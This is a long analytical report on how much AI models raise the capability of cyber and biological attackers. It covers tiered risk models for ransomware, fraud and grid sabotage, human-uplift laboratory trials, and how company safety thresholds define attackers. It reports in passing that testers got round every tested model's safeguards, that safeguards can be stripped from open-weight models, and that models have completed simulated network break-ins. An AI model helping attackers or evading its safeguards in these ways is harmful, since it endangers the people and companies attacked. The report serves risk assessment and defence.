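| OC2 | Theft of login details to sell to other criminals | Rises |
| OC3 | Flooding a company's website with traffic until it fails | Rises |
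| OC3 | Ransomware against a small company | Rises |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Falls |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Rises |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a very large electricity company | Rises |
| OC5 | Theft of designs from a weapons manufacturer | Falls |

The analysis of each scenario starts with an estimate of the expected yearly harm without AI, in which the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker are separate factors.

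In one model of ransomware against small companies, ten OC3 groups each make 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, and each success causes about $0.8 million of damage. Those assumptions give 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of damage a year.

The 6.4% is the product of the chances of success at each step of the attack. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 kinds of activity. In this scenario, for example, a group that has got into one computer has a 65% chance of spreading to the others, and an 80% chance of success at the last step, locking the victim's files. The damage consists of about $650,000 in recovery costs and an average of $165,000 in ransom, assuming 30% of victims pay $550,000 each. As a check, the researchers calculated that each group would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms,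 or $210,000 per member before costs, which they thought plausible.

Splitting harm into four factors shows how moderate help with each one compounds. If AI raised each factor by a fifth, no single change would look dramatic, but the yearly harm would roughly double, to about $212 million.

To estimate AI's effect, Murray and colleagues used two sets of test tasks, Cybench (hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (real software flaws that companies had paid people to find). They asked experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for a single scenario, ransomware against small companies, in two rounds with a discussion between them. Their answers varied much more for the numbers of attackers and attempts and for the damage than for the chances of success. One expert gave a figure for attackers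 with AI that was a third of the baseline figure without it, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

The estimates for the other eight scenarios came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model playing five invented experts. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. In the one scenario that humans also estimated, the AI's estimates of the chances of success differed from theirs by 6% on average, but its figures for attackers, attempts and damage were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the risk model multiplies the factors. The human experts expected a much larger rise in total harm than the AI did, in some comparisons more than ten times as large.

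### Results by class of attacker

Expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because Murray and colleagues picked scenarios in which they expected AI to help.

In these models, the gain from AI did not rise or fall steadily from weak attackers to strong ones. The amateur invoice fraud scenario gained most, partly because AI models can already write convincing personal emails and gather information about their recipients. The number of attacks grew most in that scenario and in the OC2 blackmail scenario. In other scenarios, a better chance of success or greater damage mattered more, and no single factor drove the results across all nine. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest influence. The AI estimators' explanation was that more attempts attract more police attention and require more equipment.

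There is reason to doubt both falls. For the weapons manufacturer, the AI estimator's rationale was that current AI tools might mislead a top state unit or slow it down, but a state could stop using a tool it found unhelpful. In the large-company scenario, the attackers' chance of success rose while the estimated ransom fell.

Murray and colleagues also identified a statistical cause. Suppose an attack does $1 million of damage nine times out of ten and $50 million the tenth time, for an average of $5.9 million. An estimator who believes AI will double the usual damage, but forgets the rare case, will estimate $2 million. The estimated average is then about two-thirds lower than before, even though the estimator expected attacks to get worse. The AI estimator made mistakes of this kind, giving narrower and more symmetric ranges than the skewed baselines it started from. Its OC5 estimate is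 therefore poor evidence that AI helps states less than criminals.

AI might also let attackers target larger, better-defended victims, so two pairs of scenarios differ mainly in the size of the victim. In the ransomware scenarios, AI increased the number of groups attacking small companies but hardly increased the number attacking large ones. In the electricity scenarios, the number of attackers rose more for large companies than for small ones, while successful attacks rose less. As Murray and colleagues acknowledge, the method can't show whether AI would bring amateurs into attacks on the grid. It multiplies a baseline of current attacks, which is zero if no amateur attempts one today.

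They also modelled a future AI that could solve every task in both Cybench and BountyBench, and expected harm rose considerably further. In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* put the best score on Cybench at about 93%, so AI could already solve nearly all the tasks in that set, but BountyBench remained much harder.

Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but they think the models can help with comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. They assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders never improve. But profitable kinds of attack attract more criminals, and companies that lose enough money spend more on security. The first effect increases losses and the second reduces them, and nobody has measured which is stronger.

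### Dividing $500 billion among the tiers

The nine scenarios cover only part of the world's cybercrime. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* instead starts with an estimate of the total, taken from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate includes direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on security, but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations. The losses victims report are far lower. In 2024, the FBI received 859,532 complaints with total losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint.

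The paper divides the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, two for each tier. It then estimates what would happen if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The table combines the two kinds in each tier.

| Tier | Successful attacks per year without AI | Harm per success | Yearly harm without AI | Yearly harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
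| AT1 | 10 million | $10,000–$20,000 | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| AT2 | 440,000 | $250,000–$550,000 | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| AT3 | 37,500 | $4 million | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| AT4 | 570 | $50 million–$500 million | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
| AT5 | 7 | $3 billion–$10 billion | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |

The harm in the last column comes from additional attacks. According to the paper, people make 80 million attempts a year to steal login details by deception, and AI adds another 20%, or 16 million. If 12% of these additional attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion. The total for all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion a year, and the two lowest tiers account for 73% of it.

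The 73% reflects the authors' assumptions and should not be read as a finding about criminals. The paper describes its parameters as the authors' own prior estimates and says they chose the baseline figures so that the ten rows would add up to $500 billion. Raising one row would therefore require lowering another.

The top row of states also fits badly with the historical record. The table implies about seven successful AT5 attacks a year, each costing at least $3 billion. The four best-known attacks that cost more than $1 billion, counting lost business, took place over about eight years, from WannaCry to Jaguar Land Rover. Governments have blamed states for only two of them. Some expensive attacks may be secret, but several multi-billion-dollar disruptions a year would be hard to hide. The baseline for AT5 is probably at least ten times too high.

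### How far access would have to fall

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* asks how tightly a company would have to restrict such a model to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year:

maximum exposure = $1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%

Exposure here means harm relative to a model that the public can use freely online. A company might reduce it by checking customers' identities, watching for misuse and training the model to refuse. The 1.5% depends on the $500 billion baseline. With a baseline of $100 billion, the company could allow about 7%, and with $1 trillion, only about 0.7%.

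Keeping out petty criminals would not be enough, because the remaining tiers would still add about $18.25 billion a year if AT1 and AT2 attackers lost all access. The paper uses the same calculation to answer the objection that defenders also have AI and can use it most effectively against mass fraud.

The paper's estimates for restricted access show how safeguards can change which attackers matter most. Low-skill criminals rarely pass identity checks, so the paper assumes they keep only 0.1% of the exposure they would have with public access. States (AT5) can pose as legitimate customers, so it assumes they keep 9%. The total falls to $0.32 billion a year, below the $1 billion limit. AT3 gangs account for about half of that, and the share from the two lowest tiers falls from 73% to 45%. But the paper has no measurements to support its exposure percentages, and if slightly more than three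 times as much misuse got past the checks, the total would exceed the limit again.

Only one of the paper's inputs for AI's effect comes from testing a model. For AT3, the paper uses a 60% chance of success, the share of runs in which Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated company network. It also calculates a chance of 8.4% by multiplying the chances of success at each step, using some figures from Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario. It does not resolve the sevenfold difference between the two estimates. At 8.4%, the AT3 tier would add about $2.5 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

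Even a model that always failed the network test would add $49.9 billion a year by this method, and a company would have to reduce exposure to 2% instead of 1.5%. The method would therefore lead to almost the same restrictions for a model that can break into a company as for one that can't. The paper avoids this problem by basing its proposed trigger for safeguards on the network test alone and using the dollar figures only to explain why the result matters.

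### A yearly total and a single incident

The $1 billion limit comes from California's law, which applies it to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total. The paper acknowledges the mismatch and uses $1 billion only as a rough reference point. However, the mismatch changes which attacker one should assume.

Under these assumptions, AI would add 1.92 million successful thefts of login details a year. Together they would cost $19.2 billion, but each would cost only $10,000, far below the $1 billion threshold. A state attack that did $10 billion of damage once in 50 years would add an average of only $0.2 billion a year, but it would exceed the threshold. A company that judges models by yearly harm should therefore worry most about fraudsters, even though their thefts would never trigger a single-incident rule.

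In the paper's table, only AT5 attacks typically cost more than $1 billion each, and AI would add about one successful AT5 attack every 380 years. By these figures, releasing the model would do tens of billions of dollars of harm a year but almost never cause a billion-dollar attack.

That conclusion depends on who the AI is assumed to help. The added AT5 attacks come from less skilled newcomers who attempt state-level operations because of AI, and nearly all of them fail. The paper's calculation leaves out any help to states that are already skilled at these attacks, on the assumption that a model at this level would not improve their operations much. Yet the table lists 72 AT5 attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success. If AI raised that chance to 11%, there would be 0.72 more successes a year, causing about $3 billion of harm, roughly 300 times the paper's figure for the tier.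 Even if 72 attempts is ten times too many, there would be an extra success about once every 14 years instead of once every 380.

Average harm can also hide the rare disasters in a lower tier. The table gives an average of $4 million for a successful AT3 attack, but the ransomware attack on Change Healthcare cost about $3.1 billion. There is no contradiction. If AT3 attackers caused one $3 billion disaster every year, it would make up only 2% of the tier's $150 billion. AI adds 4,500 successful AT3 attacks a year in the paper's calculation. If one in 37,500 crosses the threshold, the added attacks would produce about 0.12 billion-dollar incidents a year:

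chance of at least one in a year = 1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 11%

That is about 45 times the rate the paper's figures give for AT5. The one in 37,500 is only an illustration, but it shows that an assessor needs to know how damage varies within a tier, which an average doesn't reveal. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own work, since their experts estimated average yearly harm and decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount.

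Whether a cyberattack counts as catastrophic also depends on what counts as one incident. Murray and colleagues distinguish a campaign, in which one attacker tries to reach hundreds or thousands of victims, from an attack on a single victim. If a criminal used AI to defraud 100,000 people of $10,000 each, the losses would come to $1 billion, but this would be a catastrophe only if the whole campaign were counted as one incident rather than 100,000 small crimes. WannaCry and NotPetya pass the dollar threshold only because people treat all the victims of one piece of software as part of the same attack. How incidents are counted could matter more if AI lets one person run campaigns that used to need an organisation.

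Neither set of models estimates deaths from cyberattacks, so they can't show which attackers might reach the casualty threshold.

### A $100 billion attack on the power grid

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines one very large incident instead of a yearly total. It estimates that an attacker would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage. Such a blackout would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a power grid.

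A $100 billion attack would rank at or near the top of any list of single incidents, but it would account for most of a year's expected harm only if it were very likely. At a 1% chance per year, its expected harm is $1 billion a year. That chance would have to be about 68% to match the $67.9 billion that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* attributes mostly to fraud and ransomware.

GovAI studied two ways to cause the blackout. The attacker could physically damage important equipment, or could start a blackout that spreads across the grid and then prevent power from being restored. GovAI did not find, in either case, one narrow technical skill that an attacker lacks and an AI model could supply. Attackers are limited by their operational capacity, which is the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

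Some invented figures show why capacity can matter more than skill. An attacker has to disable 50 sites at the same time and has a 90% chance of success at each. If the attacker has only enough people to attack 50 sites, every attack must succeed, and the chance of that is about 0.5%. Better hackers who succeed 95% of the time would raise it to about 8%. But if the attacker keeps the original hackers and hires enough of them to attack 60 sites, the chance of disabling at least 50 is about 97%. (This assumes that the sites fail independently. If they share the same software, one security update could protect all of them, or one flaw could expose them all.)

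An OC3 group of ten people with $1 million could hardly attack that many sites at once, and it has little reason to, since a ransom from one company is an easier way to make money. GovAI thinks the most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack. They seem reluctant to do so outside a war, because the United States might retaliate or the conflict might escalate, so it is unclear whether making the attack easier for them would raise the risk much.

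AI could matter more for a group that wants mass disruption, doesn't fear retaliation and lacks the staff. It would need AI that can do the work of dozens of specialists, not only give better advice. There are early signs that AI can do some of this, such as the espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the work. But those spies didn't need all their break-ins to succeed on the same day, and the criminal in Amazon's report could move on from well-defended targets. Someone attacking the grid would have much less freedom to skip difficult sites.

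GovAI concludes that companies shouldn't use the $100 billion scenario to decide when to adopt costly safeguards designed specifically for it, because an AI that let low-skilled people carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious risks in other areas too. The argument is persuasive on timing. If AI could coordinate attacks on a hundred electricity sites, people could presumably use it against hospitals or banks, and a company that waited for evidence about the grid would be acting late. Grid attacks could still do harm before AI can coordinate them on that scale, and GovAI still considers the scenario useful for understanding smaller attacks on infrastructure.

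California's law sets its threshold at $1 billion, a hundredth of the damage in GovAI's scenario. GovAI's figures work out at about $143 per person per day without power, so a week-long blackout affecting a million people would cost $1 billion. The larger of Murray and colleagues' two OC4 sabotage scenarios cuts off about a million customers, and a customer is usually a household or business. If each customer stands for 2.5 people, the blackout would reach $1 billion in about three days. The real cost per day probably isn't constant, since backup generators run out of fuel and food spoils, but the attacker clearly doesn't have to black out a third of the country to reach the threshold.

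GovAI judges that attacks causing $10 billion of damage are qualitatively easier than those causing $100 billion, and suggests that the smaller scenario may be more useful for deciding when safeguards should apply. The choice of scenario also affects which attackers an assessor considers. A company that tested only whether its model could help with a $100 billion attack might conclude that nobody but a leading state could succeed, and miss that the model enabled a smaller group to do a tenth or a hundredth as much damage.

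## Experiments that test AI help for novices and experts

Risk models of biological attacks and cyberattacks require an estimate of how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success, and most estimates so far are guesses. Experiments can replace some of these guesses with measurements. Researchers usually assign volunteers at random to do a task with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The results apply to similar people doing the same task with the same AI models.

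### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of its kind, in which 153 people spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 trying to teach themselves laboratory biology in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The volunteers stood in for a novice working alone. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biology-related subjects. They had a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, but their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using AI. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

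Three of the five tasks formed a core series that resembles the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial used a harmless virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

Too few people succeeded in either group for this result to show that AI is useless to novices. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculated that at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

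The trial's results do count against a very large effect. By a rough calculation, the true difference is between 10 percentage points worse with AI and 7 points better. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had assumed in his risk model's AI scenario that an additional 10% of science graduates would be able to do the laboratory work. The AI models of mid-2025 probably didn't help novices that much within eight weeks.

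After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the whole core sequence, the same analysis put the gain at only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is well below the nearly threefold gain that comes from applying 1.42 to each of the sequence's three tasks, partly because AI seems to have helped much less with some tasks than with others.

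AI helped most with cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing. The AI group succeeded about 69% of the time, against 55% for the internet group, and finished about six days sooner. In the DNA assembly task, the AI models often recommended the wrong materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but their requests were no more likely to be right. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group increasingly believed AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

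AI users got further before they failed. The researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. With more than eight weeks, a novice might turn that progress into success or stay stuck at the same hard step.

More than half of the internet group managed cell culture without a teacher, though the researchers had expected the task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. This is some evidence that novices can acquire tacit knowledge alone. It is only weak evidence about weapons work, because cell culture is a routine technique with plenty of instructional videos, while Ouagrham-Gormley's examples come from work that few people have done or filmed.

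*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a similar comparison among people who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The study was a small pilot, useful for working out how to run such a trial but not for estimating the size of the effect.

### Why written plans give a different answer

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report found that non-experts who used AI to write a virology protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one compared with people who had only the internet. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. These volunteers also stood in for novices, but their task was to write a protocol, not to carry it out in a lab.

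Readers will overestimate the difference if they treat odds as probabilities. If 10% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34% of the AI group did. If 30% of the internet group did, the figure for the AI group would be about 67%, only a little more than double.

The institute scores protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that at least one essential part is missing. It also had selected protocols tried in a laboratory to check that high-scoring instructions could work. This is good evidence about the instructions, but it doesn't show that the novices who wrote them could have carried them out.

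If AI helped novices plan but they then failed in the laboratory, that alone would not explain the difference. If planning and laboratory work were independent steps, and AI tripled the chance of a good plan, it would also triple the share of people who finish, however small that share was. Hong and colleagues' results make a threefold increase unlikely.

Two other explanations fit better. Someone with eight weeks and unlimited attempts can find the faults in a bad protocol by trial and error, so starting with a good one matters less. People who can write a good plan only with AI are also probably worse at laboratory work than those who can write one unaided, so fewer of them would finish. Novices may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question, as Hong and colleagues suggest.

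The UK AI Security Institute says that novices with AI could succeed at hard tasks in its unpublished laboratory studies, and that those who consulted the AI more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link for cell culture. Where the link exists, consulting the AI may not explain the success, because diligent people might both ask more questions and do better work.

### Novices answering questions at a computer

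*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested biology novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems that required no laboratory work. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each. Some participants had experience testing AI models or writing prompts, so they may have got more out of AI than an average novice would.

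AI raised novices' accuracy in the study from about 5% to 17%, a little more than threefold. The study's summary says AI made them 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is another odds ratio. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while expert virologists scored 22% using the internet. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score.

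The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Experts with as much time might have done better. The result shows that novices with AI can reach expert-level scores on some hard questions, but not that they could replace an expert who has to notice that an experiment is going wrong.

The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did with AI. On a test of molecular biology, a model alone got 49%, and novices with AI got 25%. The novices sometimes didn't ask for the best answer, or didn't trust it when they had it. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the AI did better, which makes sense when the model knows more than they do and each question has a right answer.

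In one set of long virology tasks, AI made no clear difference. The internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper that described the method, so participants only had to interpret it. Two other problems may have affected the result: the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests. If having the paper is the main reason AI made little difference, AI adds little for a novice who already has the right document, and how much a model helps would depend on what the attacker has already found as well as on the attacker's training.

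The study also reports that about 90% of AI users gave no sign in their written responses of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Some may have had difficulty without mentioning it. The users were also answering research benchmark questions, and a model may respond differently to an exam question about virology than to an open request for help with an attack.

### Biologists, chemists and small teams

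Early experiments with experts found little effect. In January 2024, OpenAI published a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. With GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy in planning tasks rose by 0.88 on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The same month, RAND reported on small teams that had spent up to seven weeks planning fictional biological attacks. Plans by teams with AI were no more viable than plans by teams with only the internet, and all the plans had serious flaws. Both studies used models that are long out of date.

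The larger gain for biologists in OpenAI's study may have been due to chance, but it conflicts with the common claim that AI matters most for novices. The biologists had more knowledge to build on and may have known better what to ask.

Anthropic has run newer trials and published the results in its system cards, the documents that AI companies release with new models to describe their testing. Most participants in these trials used versions of the models without the usual safeguards. The table covers cards from April, June and September 2026.

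| Card | Task | People using AI | People without AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, Mythos Preview | Write a protocol for making a difficult virus | 12 biologists with doctorates | 6 | 4.3 critical errors on average, out of a possible 18 |
| April, Mythos Preview | Plan a biological catastrophe | 10 biologists with doctorates | None reported | No plan both owed much to AI and looked likely to succeed |
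| June, Mythos 5 | Plan a biological catastrophe | 5 teams of three | None reported | Every plan had critical gaps |
| June, Mythos 5 | Plan the use of a new chemical agent | 7 chemists with doctorates | 3 | Moderate help, with plans plausible only on paper |
| June, Mythos 5 | Protect a crop from an engineered disease | 6 biologists, each with an AI specialist | None reported | Two of three generalist pairs beat every specialist pair |
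| September, Mythos 5.1 | Protect a crop from an engineered disease | 5 biologists, each with an AI specialist | None reported | Specialists slightly ahead |

The June card calls some of these participants "non-expert" because they had no expertise in weapons, but they were not novices. Each of the five teams had a biologist with a doctorate, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user. The teams stood in for skilled individuals or a very small organised group.

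The virus protocol trial came closest to a proper comparison. Participants had up to 16 hours, and Anthropic reports that biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than those with only the internet. Any one of the 18 possible critical errors would make the procedure fail, and even the best protocol had two, so none would have worked as written. An attacker would still have to find and correct the errors, then do laboratory work that Anthropic describes as difficult even for experts.

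When Mythos Preview did the same task without a biologist, it averaged 4.0 critical errors, about as many as the biologists made with its help. Their doctorates therefore seem to have added little to the written protocol, and a novice might get an equally good protocol by asking the model for one. But the company ran the model alone only five times and tested no novices, and a biologist would probably be better at spotting the remaining errors.

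The crop exercise tested whether AI could make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. The six biologists who took part in June were three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists. Two of the generalists, each working with an AI specialist, produced the two best plans. The pairs finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken about 73 working days on average without AI. Anthropic considered this the strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 could substitute for world-leading specialists.

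The evidence is still thin, because if all six pairs had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five by chance. No pairs worked without AI, so the exercise also can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. In the September repeat, the specialists did slightly better, although the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists'. Together, the two exercises make it plausible that AI closes much of the gap between a trained generalist and a specialist in writing plans, but they don't show that it closes the gap between a novice and either of them.

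### Who notices the errors

Experts who tested Mythos Preview in April often said that it helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this impression might be wrong, because people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field. The September card supports this warning, as Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors into their plans. Reviewers found guesses that the model had presented as figures, and calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

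Deferring to the AI helped the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study, whereas Anthropic's testers did better when they argued with it. The tasks probably explain the difference. On a test question, the AI is usually a better judge than the novice, and a wrong answer loses one mark. In a long plan, a single uncorrected error can ruin everything after it. Suppose a plan contains four fatal errors. A novice with a 30% chance of catching each error would catch all four less than 1% of the time, while an expert with an 80% chance would do so 41% of the time. The expert would then be about 50 times as likely to end up with a usable plan.

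Experts disagree about how much Mythos 5.1 helps. In September, two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero out of four. The median rating from biologists was two, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. With so few raters, inviting a different chemist could change a company's impression of its model.

Anthropic drew its most serious conclusion about attackers who already have experts. In June it judged that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons, because the model could not replace most kinds of world-class specialist. The company said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and cited the model's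 weakness at producing original ideas and recovering from serious mistakes.

Both judgements can be true because they concern different kinds of help. A state programme that already employs leading specialists doesn't need a substitute for them, but it can still use a tool that saves them weeks of work. A wealthy group without such people would gain more from a substitute. A finding that a model hasn't crossed the threshold is therefore weak reassurance about a state. The conclusion about well-resourced teams is an extrapolation, since no team in the trials had a state programme's staff or facilities, and Anthropic couldn't test whether the biological designs worked.

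A public trial of trained biologists doing laboratory work with and without AI would help settle this, but none seems to exist. The nearest evidence shows what experts can achieve with AI. CSIS describes a 2026 project in which researchers used AI to design viruses that infect only bacteria, tested nearly 300 designs and found 16 that worked. They had specially trained AI models and a laboratory able to test hundreds of candidates. A novice given the same designs could not have identified the 5% that worked.

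### Cyberattacks without a human operator

In many cyber tests, the AI works alone, with no volunteer standing in for an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of the tasks meant for people with less than a year's experience. Two years later, the best models completed half of them, and one had solved some tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience.

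Performance on single tasks is weak evidence of whether a model can carry out a whole attack, so the institute also built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over only by completing 32 steps. An AI model first completed all 32 in April 2026, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the result in later testing was 6 of 10. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a 30% chance of finishing would require 96.3% reliability at each step, and a 60% chance would require 98.4%. A small improvement in reliability can therefore double the success rate of a long attack. But with only ten attempts each time, luck could account for much of the apparent improvement, since six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%.

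When a model gets through the whole network alone, the person who started it needs none of the hacking skill those steps would otherwise require. That is a stronger result for novices than any of the biology trials, in which a person still had to do the work or correct the plan. A success rate of 30% may be good enough for a criminal who doesn't care which company they break into, since they could expect to get into about three of every ten similar companies they attacked. Someone who needed to get into one particular company would probably fail on the first attempt.

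The test leaves out some of what a criminal has to do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that every attempt starts from the same entry point to the network, and that the results do not directly estimate how often real attacks would succeed. A real attacker also has to choose a victim, avoid arrest and make money from the break-in. Some of these tasks require judgement or contacts more than technical skill, and AI may help with them too. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that models can get into a real company's systems, but those models were not working for a novice who had to persuade them to help.

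A human attacker's skill still affects how much the AI can do. The institute's specialists spent two weeks improving the software and instructions around one model, and its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. Their best version needed about 13% of the computing budget of a less refined one to match its results. A skilled attacker could therefore get more from the same model than a novice, for less money.

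Safeguards may also hinder novices more than experts. The institute has found a way round the safeguards of every AI system it has tested, but the effort required varies. For biological requests, its experts needed ten minutes with one system and more than seven hours with another released six months later. It expects a novice would take far longer. Safeguards on cyber requests are often weaker, and people can cheaply remove them from models whose weights are public. A test of a model without safeguards therefore shows what a novice could do after obtaining such a model. Obtaining it may be the hardest step for a novice but easy for a state.

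### How volunteers differ from attackers

Volunteers in these studies had no wish to hurt anyone. Hong and colleagues paid theirs by the hour, with a completion bonus, and forbade them to study the tasks outside the sessions. A determined attacker might spend evenings and weekends on the problem for two years, so the trial may understate what a patient novice can learn. It may also overstate what that person could do without the laboratory, because the volunteers had a working one from the first day and did not need to hide what they were doing. A real novice would have to find premises, buy equipment and avoid suspicion.

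Trials also tend to miss rare people, including the gifted ones who may account for most of the danger from novices. If one novice in a thousand were exceptionally gifted at laboratory work, a group of 77 would have about a 7% chance of including at least one such person. An assessor can therefore learn little about the most able novices from a trial that finds no average effect.

New models come out faster than anyone can test them in a laboratory. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, most of the models in their trial had successors. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI scored 28% on the virology test. In June 2026, Mythos 5 scored 56% on the same test without a human. The 2025 trial showed that better scores don't guarantee better laboratory work, but finding little benefit from last year's models doesn't establish that this year's are harmless. Hong and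 colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

CSIS has called for tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a given model. Researchers can recruit novices and experts, and a company can assemble a team of three for 16 hours. But no public trial can reproduce a state programme, which has hundreds of specialists, secret data and years to learn from failures. The best public evidence about states is experts' opinions of how much a model would have helped them, and these may reflect the experts' own work more than a government's.

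## Which attacker AI companies and standards bodies assume

An AI company that has run such trials compares the results with its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. The framework's wording determines which results count. If a threshold concerns novices, a trial in which the model greatly helped expert biologists may not trigger any new safeguards.

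OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model needs safeguards before release if it reaches the lower one, High, and also during development if it reaches Critical. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds (CB-1 and CB-2 in Anthropic's system cards), the first for known chemical and biological weapons and the second for novel ones. The table also includes Google DeepMind's cyber threshold of September 2025, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reproduces. The column of implied attackers is a judgement based on the rest of each threshold's wording.

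| Threshold | Attacker named | Attacker implied | Harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Novice, not working for a state | More frequent attacks with known weapons | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can do all the work | Skilled individual | A novel weapon that could kill millions | None given |
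| Anthropic, CB-1 | "Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Novice | Catastrophic damage from known weapons | None given |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | "A well-resourced team" | Organised group | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse | AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | None | Anyone who already carries out attacks | Many more attacks of existing kinds | None given |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | None | Anyone with access to the model | Catastrophe from hacking military or industrial systems | None given |
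| Google DeepMind, cyber | None | Anyone attempting a high-impact attack | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

OpenAI's wording may soon change. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

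### Novices with known weapons, experts with novel ones

OpenAI and Anthropic each set two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower one concerns novices seeking known weapons, and the higher one concerns experts or well-funded teams seeking novel weapons. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, uses the same two combinations and adds a level between them for highly skilled people seeking known high-impact weapons. Amazon's framework, also from February 2025, has a single threshold for these weapons, which concerns people who are not experts in the subject. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework also has a single threshold, for attackers with low to medium resources.

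The U.S. government used a similar description in 2023 in Executive Order 14110, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute quotes in its draft guideline. The order defined dangerous models partly by whether they could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons much easier for "non-experts" to obtain or use. For cyberattacks, it referred to powerful operations against a wide range of targets but did not specify the attacker. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the companies' thresholds still look much like its definition.

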